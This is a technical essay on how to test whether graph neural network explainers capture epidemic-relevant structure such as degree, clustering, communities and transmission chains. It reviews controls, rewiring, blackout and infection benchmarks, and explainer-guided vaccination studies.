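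## How can scores on nodes and edges be tested against degree, clustering and communities?

Even an explainer that describes a GNN's calculation exactly scores particular nodes, edges and input features, whereas much of epidemic theory is about whole networks. For example, Miller (2008), in *Spread of infectious disease through clustered populations*, found that for a given degree distribution and average transmissibility, clustering is the main influence on how fast an epidemic grows. Saying that clustering slows an epidemic means comparing the network with one that has the same degrees but fewer triangles. A heat map lacks this comparison because it only colours the nodes or edges of one network by their scores.

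The two triangles and the ring of six from earlier show the difference. If the triangles are a–b–c and d–e–f, replacing the edges a–b and d–e with a–d and b–e turns them into the ring. The table gives the average outbreak at T = 0.5, including the first case, who is chosen at random:

| Network | Average outbreak | Reduction from removing any one edge |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | 2.25 | 0.21 |
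| Ring of six | 2.86 | 0.52 |

In the SIR model, removing an edge never helps a disease spread, so an explainer that correctly measures the effect of removal gives every edge of a triangle a positive score. Yet arranging edges in triangles keeps outbreaks smaller than arranging the same number of edges in a ring. All edges within each network have the same effect, so if the explainer rescales its highest score to 1, the heat maps for both networks show 1 everywhere.

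Node scores raise the same problem. *Beyond ranking nodes* (Bucur and Holme, 2019) gives an example using closeness, the inverse of a node's average distance to the others. Two small graphs each contain a node with a closeness of 3/5, but this node is the most important in one graph and of intermediate importance in the other. A correct ranking within each network therefore doesn't show which network's nodes are more dangerous.

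### Comparing scores with degree

The simplest test is to correlate node scores with degree or core number (the k-core shell a node belongs to). If the explainer scores edges, we must first convert them to node scores, for example by summing the scores of each node's edges. Summing favours hubs whatever the edge scores are. If every edge in the five-person network scores 1, H gets 4, A and B get 2, and C and D get 1, which are their degrees.

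Random scores do almost as well. If edge scores are independent, with mean μ and variance σ², the correlation between a node's total and its degree k is

√[μ² Var(k) / (μ² Var(k) + σ² E[k])].

For scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this is 0.87 in a Poisson network with mean degree 4 and 0.98 in the network where 10% of nodes are hubs with 22 edges and the rest have two.

Averaging a node's edge scores removes this advantage, but the highest random averages then go mostly to nodes with few edges, because their averages vary more. The standard deviation is 0.20 for nodes with two edges and 0.06 for hubs. Taking each node's highest edge score favours hubs again, with an expected value of 0.96 for a hub and 0.67 for a node with two edges. A fairer test is to shuffle the scores among the edges many times, recalculate the node scores each time, and see whether the real correlation exceeds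 those from the shuffled scores. This matters in practice because researchers have measured a degree bias in explanations of gene networks.

Even if a correlation between scores and degree survives shuffling, the scores may be following another centrality measure. *Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks* (2018) compared 17 centrality measures on 212 networks. In unweighted networks, 97% of the average correlations between pairs of measures were above 0.5. *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (Bi, Jiao and Zhou, 2025) found a group of seven measures that agreed on the order of at least 85% of node pairs, ignoring ties. Scores that follow one of these measures will usually follow the others. However, Collective Influence, which aims to find the best nodes to remove, had a correlation below 0.5 with every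 other measure in that study, so an explainer could find those nodes without matching degree closely.

Testing what the scores predict after accounting for degree is more informative. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) did this on 24 networks of interacting proteins, using a structural score to predict the size of a GNN's error at each node. Adding a variable to a regression, even a meaningless one, cannot reduce the variance it explains in the data used to fit it, so the study used 1,000 random permutations per network to estimate how much a meaningless score would appear to explain. The real score explained more than this in 19 of the 24 networks.

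### Rewiring the network

The change from triangles to a ring is a double-edge swap, the basic step of degree-preserving rewiring. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) describes the procedure, which picks two edges at random, exchanges their ends, and rejects the swap if either new edge already exists. Many such swaps produce a network that is random apart from its degrees.

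Comparing a network with random ones can lead to a different conclusion when the random networks keep the original's degrees. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared neural networks wired like a brain with randomly wired ones. The brain wiring seemed to have an advantage, but the advantage disappeared when the random networks had the same degrees.

Random swaps change too much to isolate clustering, however. The swap that produced the ring removed both triangles but also connected two separate groups. More selective methods exist:

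- *Quantifying randomness in real networks* (2015) describes a series of random networks that match the original's average degree, then its degree distribution, then the correlations between neighbours' degrees, and then its clustering. Six real networks were essentially random once all of these matched, although a few properties of some networks remained unexplained.
- *Generalised network clustering and its dynamical implications* (2010) lists rewiring schemes that remove or add clustering while keeping degrees fixed. For example, in a path a–b–c–d–e, replacing a–b and d–e with b–d and a–e creates the triangle b–c–d.
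- *A network with tunable clustering, degree correlation and degree distribution* (2012) gives a scheme for its own model networks that lowers clustering without changing how the degrees of neighbours are correlated.

To test community structure, we can choose swaps that move edges between groups and discard those that change the number of triangles. Even then, correlations between more distant nodes may change, as Gleeson and colleagues warned.

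The infection and recovery probabilities should be the same on the original and rewired networks, so that the disease doesn't change. *Multi-scale Local Network Structure Critically Impacts Epidemic Spread and Interventions* kept them fixed for this reason. Setting transmission to the same multiple of each network's epidemic threshold would remove part of the effect we want to measure.

The outcome that a GNN predicts also matters. In that study's simulations on contacts in Mexico City, quarantining a small share of people could stop an epidemic on the original network, but on the rewired networks even extensive quarantine left a large share of people infected. A GNN that predicts only outbreaks without quarantine might therefore not need to learn the structural difference between these networks.

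We can then compare how the simulated outbreaks, the GNN's predictions and the explanations respond to the rewiring:

| Simulated outbreaks | Predictions | Explanations | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Change to match | Change | The explanations may reflect the structure |
| Change | Stay the same | Stay the same | The GNN ignores the structure |
| Change | Change to match | Stay the same | The explainer misses what the GNN uses |
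| Stay the same | Change | Change | The GNN responds to something irrelevant to the spread |

In the second case, the explainer may be perfectly faithful to the model. This case is quite possible, because some GNNs barely respond to rewiring. *Two-Sample Testing for Random Graphs without Vertex Correspondence* (2026) rewired 5% of the edges in one set of graphs, which removed 25% of their triangles. Tests based on the outputs of untrained GINs could not reliably tell these graphs from unaltered ones, even with 64 graphs in each group. Tests that counted cycles needed only a few graphs. When the rewiring also preserved the labels from the Weisfeiler–Leman test, the GIN's output did not change. Training cannot change this unless the nodes have distinguishing inputs, such as a known seed.

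Testing an explanation of a particular GNN requires running that same GNN on the rewired network. Training a new GNN on the rewired network instead shows whether the original edges are useful to GNNs of that kind. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) trained new GNNs in this way, keeping the features, starting weights and training budget the same. In two comparisons, rewiring removed 52% and 93% of the benefit of using edges, but in another, the GNN trained on the rewired network forecast better than the one trained on the real network.

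### Rerunning the outbreak

With a simulator, we can measure the effect of a node or edge directly by removing it and running the outbreak again. It helps to use the same random draws both times, because chance differences between outbreaks can otherwise hide a small effect. We can do this by marking the edges once and measuring the outbreak with and without the node or edge. Bucur and Holme avoided this noise by calculating exact average outbreak sizes for every starting node in all connected graphs of six to ten nodes. There are 11.7 million such graphs with ten nodes, and each took about 0.2 seconds.

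The effect we measure has to match the use we have in mind. These are the results for the five-person network at T = 0.4, with a random other person as the first case in the last column:

| Person | Degree | Others infected if this person is the first case | Infections prevented in others by vaccinating this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 1.79 | 0.52 |
| A or B | 2 | 1.39 | 0.09 |
| C or D | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |

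Removing the edge H–C reduces the average outbreak by 0.38 people, compared with 0.27 for A–B. But vaccinating C protects nobody else, because C is not on a path between any two other people. An edge can therefore have a large effect even when vaccinating the person at one end of it would do little to protect others.

Every column of the table ranks the five people by degree, so this network cannot show whether an explainer found the spreaders or just counted edges. A useful test needs a network where the rankings differ, such as the two groups connected only through X, who has just two contacts. The test also has to specify whether the goal is to find one spreader or several. Bi and colleagues ranked their 16 measures by how well they identified the best single spreader and then by how well they identified the best set, and the two rankings were negatively correlated.

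Removing one item at a time also understates the role of edges that can replace each other. In the earlier example of two groups of 500 people with five edges between them, an epidemic in the first group has an 85% chance of starting one in the second. Removing one of those edges lowers the chance only to 79%. The reductions from removing each edge alone add up to 34 percentage points, but removing all five together would reduce the chance to zero. Someone who tested each edge separately could easily miss the community structure.

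Shapley values solve this problem by averaging each edge's effect over every order in which the edges could be added. Here each of the five edges gets 17 percentage points, for a total of the full 85%.

Shen, Gilad and Roy (2026), in *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks*, use the same idea to divide credit among a fixed set of seeds. They simulate which edges transmit, find which seeds can reach each person, and split the credit for that person equally among those seeds, because each is equally likely to come first in a random order. Averaging these shares over many simulations approximates each seed's Shapley value. Calculating the value exactly is intractable in general once the cascade lasts more than one step.

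They tested the method on a Twitter network of members of the US Congress, using the ten members with the most outgoing edges as seeds. Steve Scalise ranked fifth by outgoing edges but first by Shapley value, while Chuck Schumer dropped from fourth to seventh because his reach overlapped with that of other seeds. Across all ten, the rank correlation with Shapley value was 0.77 for the number of outgoing edges and 0.30 for PageRank, which measures how often a random walker visits a node.

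These values would be a good standard for an explainer that has to credit several known seeds. They don't credit people who pass the infection on without starting it, so X would get no credit unless X was a seed. *Sphere of Influence Centrality via Shapley Values* (2026) applies Shapley values to all nodes and finds that they usually beat degree at selecting nodes, but the paper measures how much of the network the nodes can reach, not how far a disease spreads.

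### Giving the model named features

Another approach is to calculate structural measures in advance and use them as the model's inputs, so that an explainer can score "degree" or "clustering coefficient" directly. Rodrigues, Peron and colleagues (2019), in *A machine learning approach to predicting dynamical observables from network structure*, used seven such measures in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the size of an outbreak from each starting node. Core number was the most important measure for both a network of US airports and the Hamsterster social network. Degree was almost as important, but only for the airports. The transmissibility was 0.3, more than ten times the airport network's threshold according to the degree formula, so the ranking may not hold near the threshold.

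*Transfer Learning for Node Regression Applied to Spreading Prediction* (Mežnar, Lavrač and Škrlj, 2021) made an early comparison between GNNs and XGBoost, which builds decision trees that correct each other's errors. The models predicted the peak of an epidemic and when it would occur. XGBoost, with five centrality measures as inputs, had a lower average error than two GNNs, GIN and a graph attention network, on all five networks, although some of the differences were tiny. The GNNs also received centrality measures as inputs. Mežnar and colleagues suggest that the choice of features and the small amount of training data may explain the GNNs' poor results.

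Their errors for the size of the peak on Hamsterster, as a share of all nodes, also show how little the centralities had to explain:

| Model | Whole network | Largest connected part |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with centralities | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| GIN | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| Graph attention network | 0.153 | 0.046 |
| XGBoost with random numbers | 0.292 | 0.051 |

The network has 148 separate parts, and an outbreak cannot leave the part where it starts. Within the largest part, random numbers did nearly as well as centralities. This is unsurprising because the infection and recovery probabilities imply a transmissibility of about 0.91, at which nearly everyone in a well-connected part gets infected. Much of the centralities' apparent value therefore came from indicating which part contained the first case.

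In *A graph neural network based on feature network for identifying influential nodes*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) chose a more informative transmissibility, twice the threshold from the degree formula. They trained GCNs to identify the top 5% of spreaders on six networks, then removed one input feature at a time. The most important feature overall was the conductance of a node's egonet (the node and its neighbours), which compares the number of edges leaving the egonet with the egonet's size.

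This result is plausible, because *Multi-scale Local Network Structure Critically Impacts Epidemic Spread and Interventions* found that small groups with low conductance often escaped infection. But conductance ranked first on only three of the six networks. On Hamsterster, removing any one feature made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues also used the test data to decide when to stop training, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence.

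Their experiment also cannot show that conductance matters more than degree. Before training, they grouped measures with correlations above 0.9 and kept only some of them, which removed degree on five of the six networks. A related measure, based on the degrees of a node and its neighbours, remained and could serve as a proxy for degree.

### When centralities share the credit

Correlated features make credit ambiguous even when the model is perfect. Suppose outbreak size depends only on degree, and core number has a correlation of 0.9 with degree. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three kinds of importance, which for a linear relationship give these shares of the variance:

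| Importance | Degree | Core number |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: the feature alone | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Conditional: added after the other feature | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley: average over both orders | 0.595 | 0.405 |

Core number has no effect here, but it gets 40% of the Shapley credit. Conditional importance correctly gives core number zero credit, but it makes degree look minor. Removing one feature at a time, as Hu and colleagues did, is closest to conditional importance. If two features carry exactly the same information, each appears useless because the other can replace it.

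Mežnar and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to explain one prediction, and the result was confusing. The node had low eigenvector centrality, meaning that its neighbours were not very central, and this raised the prediction from 0.788 to 0.918. Its low degree and small number of second neighbours lowered the prediction. These measures usually rise and fall together, so their separate contributions are little help in predicting what would happen if the node had more neighbours.

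Retraining can also reverse the order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every feature without ties. Equally good models may rely on different features from the same correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change with them. In a survey of 77 datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features were then reported as tied. For epidemics, "degree or core number" may often be the most precise answer available from a single network.

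Training on many networks can separate the effect of being a hub from that of being in the core, provided that some of the networks have hubs outside the core. It also allows the model to use features of the whole network. When Bucur and Holme predicted outbreak sizes across all small graphs, combinations of two or more measures explained at least 91% of the variance. The best combinations typically included one measure sensitive to the number of edges in the graph. Similarly, a GNN could take the whole network's clustering coefficient as an input and train on rewired networks with identical degrees. A negative score for that input would be the closest an explainer could come to showing that clustering slows the epidemic.

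### Controls for a sound test

All these comparisons need at least three controls, which should go through the same steps as the real scores:

| Control | What it means if the explainer does no better |
|---|---|
| Random scores | The result may come from how the test combines scores |
| Degree alone | The explainer adds nothing to counting contacts |
| The same GNN with untrained weights | The result may come from the network and the GNN's design, not from training |

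For edges, the degree control can use the sum or product of the degrees at the two ends. The explainer should beat the strongest control. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) applies this rule in its strictest test, where the real result must exceed the 95th percentile of the results from every type of control.

Tests also need several independent networks, because nodes in the same outbreak affect each other. With two original and two rewired networks, there are six ways to label two of the four as original, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/3. With four of each, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

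## Do explainers find spreading structure when the answer is known?

A researcher who generates the data can decide in advance which nodes or edges matter, then check whether an explainer finds them. Higgins and colleagues did this in 2026 by planting signals in small graphs. An earlier benchmark used simulated blackouts, and a few smaller studies have used simulated infections.

### Signals planted in small graphs

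Higgins and colleagues gave every node one number, as if it were the activity of a gene, and trained a GNN to tell whether a planted signal was up or down. Background nodes had random values around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The signal took one of four forms:

- **Needle:** one node out of 8 decides the label.
- **Hub:** in a graph of 10 nodes, a central node is shifted by 0.8 and its neighbours by 2.
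- **Module:** five connected nodes out of 12 shift together.
- **Cascade:** five nodes out of 12 have values that rise along a chain from 0.5 to 1.5, or the same values with a minus sign.

The GNN had three rounds of message passing, in which each node summed its neighbours' messages, and it classified every test graph correctly. Higgins and colleagues then calculated the share of total attribution that fell on the planted nodes, ignoring signs. The last column shows what this share would be if every node got the same score.

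| Signal | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.60 if the hub has five neighbours |
| Module | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

On the module and the cascade, saliency and GNNExplainer were only slightly better than equal scores. They did better at choosing a single node. Saliency ranked a planted node first in 90% of the cascade graphs and all of the needle graphs, while integrated gradients and LRP ranked the needle first in only 70% of the needle graphs. Higgins and colleagues conclude that saliency suits single drivers, and that integrated gradients and LRP suit signals spread over many nodes.

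The cascade results may have a simpler explanation. The planted values all have the same sign, so the 12 inputs add up to about 5 or −5, and noise changes this total by only about 1. A GNN could therefore classify almost every graph correctly by adding up all the inputs and ignoring the edges. Saliency would be equal for all nodes. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, would multiply that equal saliency by each node's value, so the planted nodes would score higher because their values are larger than the background's.

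| Share of attribution on the cascade | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Expected if the GNN only adds up the inputs | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The reported shares are close to those of a model that knows nothing about the chain, so the benchmark can't show that integrated gradients found a cascade, although the GNN may still have used the edges. Ranking nodes by input size would have done nearly as well. Saliency's low share may also be faithful, if the GNN was as sensitive to background nodes as to those in the chain.

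The shares also changed between experiments. When Higgins and colleagues compared several versions of LRP, the GNN for the needle was right only 80% of the time, and the same version of LRP put 0.16 of its attribution on the needle instead of 0.65. The share it put on the cascade rose from 0.77 to 0.87.

More importantly for epidemics, nothing spreads in these graphs. Higgins and colleagues set the nodes' values directly and define the label as a weighted sum of the planted values. The values rise along the chain, but no node's value causes the next. An explainer that highlights all five nodes has found the inputs to a sum, which is much easier than identifying who infected whom.

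### Known cancer genes

Higgins and colleagues also trained a GNN on gene activity in 1,109 breast tumours and 113 normal tissue samples, using a network from STRING, a database of protein interactions. The GNN reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on validation data. Nobody knows the complete correct explanation for a tumour, so the researchers checked whether attribution was concentrated around four genes with an established role in cancer: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC.

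For integrated gradients, the average score among these genes and their neighbours was 4 to 11 times the average elsewhere. The ratio was between 2 and 3 for saliency and below 0.3 for GNNExplainer. But a few very high scores account for the high ratio for integrated gradients. A randomly chosen gene from one of these neighbourhoods outscored a randomly chosen gene from elsewhere less than 30% of the time.

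Attribution scores peaked one step away from the cancer gene. Around ESR1, for example, the average integrated gradients score was 0 at the gene, 0.093 one step away, 0.017 at two steps and 0.0008 at three. Higgins and colleagues compare this pattern to the eye of a storm and suggest that the signal lies more in a hub's neighbourhood than in the hub itself.

The zero score at the centre may be an artefact, however. Integrated gradients gave all four genes a score of zero, and LRP and GNNExplainer also gave BRCA1 zero, while saliency gave ESR1 and TP53 high scores. Inputs of zero would produce this pattern, for example if the genes' activity values were missing. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and LRP always give an input of zero a score of zero, but saliency can give it a high score.

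Degree could also explain the peak among the neighbours. A gene's neighbours tend to be better connected than the average gene, so if well-connected genes tend to get high scores, there will also be a peak around many genes unrelated to cancer. Higgins and colleagues call for controls matched by degree.

Higgins and colleagues measured how far degree affected a "hub score", which divides the average attribution one and two steps from a gene by the average at three steps or more. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between this score and degree was 0.72. Degree explained only 20% of the variance in the score itself, because a few genes had extreme values. When they removed the linear effect of degree, BRCA1 dropped from rank 900 to 2,037 among about 11,000 genes, but ESR1 only moved from 20 to 27.

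Combining several explainers reduced the share of variance explained by degree to 2%, which Higgins and colleagues present as a correction of the bias. But the best-tuned combination had a rank correlation of 0.79 with degree, higher than that of integrated gradients alone. A list of top genes chosen by the combined score therefore still largely follows degree.

Part of this correlation may come from the way the hub score averages attribution. Suppose 1% of genes receive high attribution at random and the rest receive none. A gene with five neighbours has about a 5% chance of being next to a high-attribution gene, while a gene with 500 neighbours is almost certain to be. For most genes with few neighbours, the average attribution one step away is therefore zero, so they rank below the hubs even though the attributions are random. Shuffling the attributions among the genes would show how much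 of the 0.72 correlation remains.

### Simulated blackouts

Blackouts are real cascades, in which one power line's failure can cause others. *PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) simulated them on four grids: a model of the British transmission system and three standard test grids, IEEE24, IEEE39 and IEEE118, named for their numbers of nodes. Each edge is a power line or transformer.

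A simulation removes one or more lines from a working grid. The simulator recalculates how power flows through the remaining lines and disconnects any that are overloaded, which can overload others. The GNN receives the grid without the lines removed at the start, along with data such as each line's flow and capacity. It predicts whether some demand will go unmet and whether more lines will be disconnected.

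Varbella and colleagues explained the cases in which both happened. They treated the lines that tripped after the initial failure as the correct answer and scored explainers by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of tripped lines that the explainer selected and the share of other lines that it left out. Random selection gives about 0.5.

GSAT did best by far, reaching about 0.9 on IEEE24 and almost 0.8 on the British grid. While training on the whole dataset, it learns which edges to focus on, and it adds randomness so that the GNN keeps only the edges it needs. Grad-CAM, which uses the GNN's internal representations, and occlusion, which removes one edge at a time, found a few tripped lines. No method succeeded on IEEE39 or IEEE118, but those grids had only 154 and 11 suitable cases, compared with 3,416 on IEEE24 and 2,236 on the British grid.

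GSAT's result on IEEE24 is nearly as good as the test allows. Explainers had to select eight lines, the largest number that tripped in any case, but an average of only 2.4 lines tripped per case. Even a selection that included every tripped line would therefore usually include several that had not tripped, and its balanced accuracy would average about 0.92.

But GSAT had an advantage, because all the cases in a dataset come from the same grid and each line can be recognised by its fixed electrical properties. A method that trains on thousands of cases can learn which lines are generally weak without working out what happened in a particular blackout. A good control would be to name the same lines for every blackout, the ones that trip most often. Varbella and colleagues compared the explainers only with random scores, the correct answer and its inverse.

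The methods ranked very differently on faithfulness, which Varbella and colleagues measured by how much the prediction changed when they removed the explanation. Saliency and integrated gradients were the most faithful methods on the three IEEE grids, although all methods scored close to zero on IEEE118. On the British grid, occlusion and Grad-CAM did well. Varbella and colleagues report that explanations from faithful methods such as saliency and integrated gradients included no tripped lines. Taken literally, this is worse than chance on IEEE24, where eight randomly chosen lines would include a tripped one in about 40% of cases.

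The tripped lines were the correct explanation, but they were not faithful to the model. Removing them had no real effect on its predictions for IEEE39 and IEEE118, and only a marginal effect for the British grid. The GNN evidently predicted blackouts in another way, so an explainer could not be faithful to it and also name the tripped lines. Even so, Varbella and colleagues found that GSAT did well on both standards, the only explainer to do so.

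### Are the tripped lines the right answer?

Suppose three separate routes connect a power station to a town, each made of three lines in a row. Each route carries 40 megawatts, and its middle line trips above 50. If the middle line of the first route fails, the other two routes must carry 60 megawatts each. Their middle lines trip, and the town loses power.

In PowerGraph, the correct answer is the middle lines of the second and third routes. But the blackout started when a line on the first route failed, and that line is no longer in the graph, so an explainer that scores edges cannot select it. In an epidemic, this would be like deleting the first case from the network and expecting an explanation of the outbreak to list the people who fell ill later.

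The tripped lines are still part of the causal chain, because the town would have kept its power if both had been able to carry 60 megawatts. Removing a line from the GNN's input doesn't test this, because the input then represents a grid that has already lost the line, not one where the line stayed in service. If we remove one of the two lines, the last route is even more overloaded, so the prediction should stay the same. If we remove both, the prediction should change, but only because no line is left to trip and the blackout no longer counts as a cascade.

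A better test would be to raise the limits of some lines, rerun the simulation and see whether the town keeps its power. The limits are also among the GNN's inputs, so we could make the same change there and compare the GNN's prediction with the simulation's result.

The example also shows why results for blackouts may not apply to epidemics. The three middle lines share no endpoints, yet when one fails, its power shifts to the others and overloads them. A disease can only spread from a person to one of their contacts. Removing an edge can also start a cascade in a power grid, but it never helps a disease spread in the SIR model.

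Later work has mostly used PowerGraph to improve predictions. *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to test how well a flow-based GNN classifies the cases. *Physics-Aware Random Walk Fingerprints for Scalable Power Grid Graph Classification* (2026) also predicts which grids will fail, without giving the model the lists of tripped lines.

Newer data could support a better standard. *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* (2026) simulates cascades on European grids and labels each line by the round in which it failed, which separates the initial failures from the later ones. The cascades lasted an average of 2.6 rounds in the Swiss grid and 16 in the French one. PowerGraph's files also record the order in which lines tripped, but its benchmark of explainers does not use that order.

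### Simulated infections

Tests on infections are closer to epidemic theory, though the most common one doesn't simulate an epidemic. In the Infection benchmark, as Longa and colleagues use it, some nodes are infected and the GNN has to classify every node as zero, one, two, or more than two steps from the nearest infected node. For a node one or two steps away, any path of that length from an infected node is a correct explanation. For a node further away, the correct explanation is the whole set of paths of up to two steps that lead to it, since the GNN has to check that none of them starts at an infected node. The labels don't depend on chance, so the benchmark tests whether an explainer can find a short path.

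Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, simulated an outbreak in a directed network of 1,000 people. At the start, 2% were infected. In each of four steps, every infected person passed the disease to each neighbour with probability 0.6, and nobody recovered. The simulation recorded the chain of infections that reached each person. A GNN with four rounds of message passing predicted with 82.5% accuracy who would be infected, compared with 83.1% for a predictor given the network, the starting cases and the infection rule.

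Xiong and colleagues' explainer extends LRP from nodes to walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each round of message passing, along which information reaches the prediction. LRP gives each walk a score, but there are far too many walks to score them all, so Xiong and colleagues work backwards through the GNN one round at a time and keep only the best continuation from each node. This approximate search finds the top 25 walks in about a second.

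The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time. Two methods that built chains from the edge scores of integrated gradients did clearly worse. An edge score adds up everything that passes through the edge, so it cannot show which edges belong to the same chain.

This is the best evidence so far that an explainer can be correct about a simulated epidemic. The explainer benefits from the match between four steps of infection and four rounds of message passing, because each possible chain corresponds to a walk through the GNN. The task may also be easier than it looks. In Xiong and colleagues' illustrated example, only three chains could have reached the person, and a detector that knew the infection rule did about as well as the explainer without using the GNN. A GNN with untrained weights would be a useful control.

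A comparison by He and colleagues also suggests some caution about the approximation. They trained a GNN on the distance task and ran an exact search for the best path, scoring paths with derivatives. In one example, where an infected node was three steps away, the exact search found the true path but the approximate search for walks did not.

### When contacts happen at different times

In real outbreaks the order of contacts matters, since a person can't pass on a disease before catching it. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, simulated a disease among 500 people with 20 contacts per time step. A contact between an infected and a healthy person transmitted the disease with probability 0.1 if both wore masks and 0.9 otherwise. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted a chain of contacts as correct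 if its probability was above 5%.

Their GNN keeps a memory for each person, updates it after every contact, and uses a final stage to turn the memories into predictions. The best possible accuracy was about 84%, and the GNN reached 81% to 82%. The table shows how often an explainer's top-ranked contacts contained a complete chain from a starting case to the person in question, averaged over different numbers of contacts.

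| Method | Complete chains found |
|---|---|
| New method, based on LRP | 0.84 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 |
| Derivative times input | 0.13 |
| New method, final stage only | 0.10 |
| TGNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of important contacts | 0.06 |

Early contacts affect the prediction mainly through the memories. An explainer that examines only the final stage therefore finds at best the last few links of the chain, as the results for TGNNExplainer and the restricted version of the new method show. The rule for passing relevance back through the GNN evidently also affects the scores, because multiplying the derivative by the input covers the memories too but scored only 0.13, while a version of the new method that credits the same inputs scored 0.56.

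Even the new method can miss part of a chain when it scores contacts separately. In one example, it gave positive scores to two of the three contacts in the true chain and a negative score to the third. When Xiong and colleagues scored sets of three contacts together, the true chain ranked first. No method found the less likely chains in the case they illustrate. They consider this reasonable because the GNN can predict well after recognising one chain, but someone trying to stop the outbreak would want to know about the others.

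Both epidemic studies come from the group that developed the best-performing methods, and neither tested whether GNNExplainer can find chains. The 2026 study also left out integrated gradients. The two studies support using LRP to trace infections if it scores whole paths or covers the GNN's memory, but they provide little evidence about the usual heat maps of nodes and edges.

These studies also don't look for superspreaders. Each explanation traces one person's infection back to its source. To measure influence, we could explain everyone's infection and count how many transmission chains pass through each person. In the five-person network, if the outbreak starts with A, the chains to C and D both pass through H. We could then compare these counts with the number of infections that removing each person prevents in the simulator, but neither study did this.

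## Does vaccinating the nodes an explainer picks show that it found the superspreaders?

Another way to test an explainer is to vaccinate the nodes it ranks highest. If those nodes drive the spread, this should shrink the next outbreak more than vaccinating the same number of other nodes. Branda, Defilippo and colleagues (2026), in *From data to decisions*, tried this with simulated measles. On one network, vaccinating the explainer's choices cut the peak of the epidemic from 74% of the population to 31%, a far lower peak than with the usual centrality rankings. However, on at least some of the networks, the explainer's strategy vaccinated many more people before the peak than the other strategies did.

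### From an explanation to a vaccination list

The experiment builds on the approach of *ExDiff*, which has several of the same authors. ExDiff offers saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as explainers. In its case study, the GNN predicted nodes' states with an AUC of 0.97 on training data and 0.85 on validation data, and the explainers highlighted the edges that contributed most. ExDiff also simulates random vaccination and vaccination by betweenness but, unlike the measles study, it reports no outbreak in which an explainer chose whom to vaccinate.

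Its simulation uses the SIRVD model, which extends SIR with vaccinated and deceased people. Branda and colleagues estimated the parameters from Italian measles data for 2018 and 2019. The infection parameter is β = 0.84 and the recovery parameter is γ = 0.44 per step, where a step is a month. Vaccination gives complete immunity. They ran every strategy five times, for 24 steps, on six networks:

- four artificial networks of 1,000 nodes: a small-world network, a BA network, a random geometric graph, which connects points that lie close together, and a block model with four communities
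- a synthetic population of 964 people based on Seattle
- 80 people in a Malawian village, with 139 contacts that wearable sensors recorded on one day.

The explainer's vaccination list comes from a simulation without vaccination:

1. A GCN with two rounds of message passing learns to classify the nodes' states.
2. Integrated gradients scores every edge.
3. The edge scores are combined into one score per node.
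4. The 30% of nodes with the highest scores receive the vaccine, and the simulation runs again.

In a separate experiment, Branda and colleagues started with the best ordinary vaccination strategy and then removed the 70% of edges with the highest scores, as a quarantine might.

Neither ExDiff, nor the measles study, nor an earlier description of the framework, *A Framework Based on Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Modelling Spreading Processes* (2024), specifies the nodes' input features. If the inputs included each node's current state, the GCN could largely copy it to the output without using the network. If they included degree or betweenness, the explainer might only be returning a ranking the modeller supplied. If step 3 adds up the edge scores, it favours hubs whatever the GCN learned.

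### The results

The table shows the largest share of the population infected at once, averaged over the five runs. "Percolation" is a strategy based on optimal percolation.

| Network | No vaccination | Random | Betweenness | Percolation | Explainer's top 30% of nodes vaccinated | Explainer's top 70% of edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 63% | 61% | 57% | 60% | 8% | 54% |
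| BA | 74% | 72% | 63% | 64% | 31% | 63% |
| Random geometric | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 22% | 94% |
| Block model | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 54% | 94% |
| Seattle | 62% | 63% | 60% | 61% | 31% | 59% |
| Malawi | 39% | 35% | 34% | 33% | 11% | 32% |

Branda and colleagues conclude that explanation-guided strategies consistently outperformed traditional heuristics. They attribute this to insights from the trained model that fixed measures of network position don't provide.

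### Unequal doses

The explainer's strategy vaccinated 30% of each population, which was 289 people in the Seattle network and 24 in the Malawian village. Branda and colleagues do not report how many people the other strategies vaccinated. They give only a vaccination probability, which was 5% for random vaccination and 20% for betweenness and percolation.

Nobody in the model is infected and vaccinated at once, so the share of people infected at the peak limits how many could have been vaccinated by then. On the block model, 95% of the population was infected at the peak under the betweenness strategy, so at most about 5% could have been vaccinated. The same holds for the random geometric graph. Measles evidently spread through these networks before most of the planned vaccinations took place.

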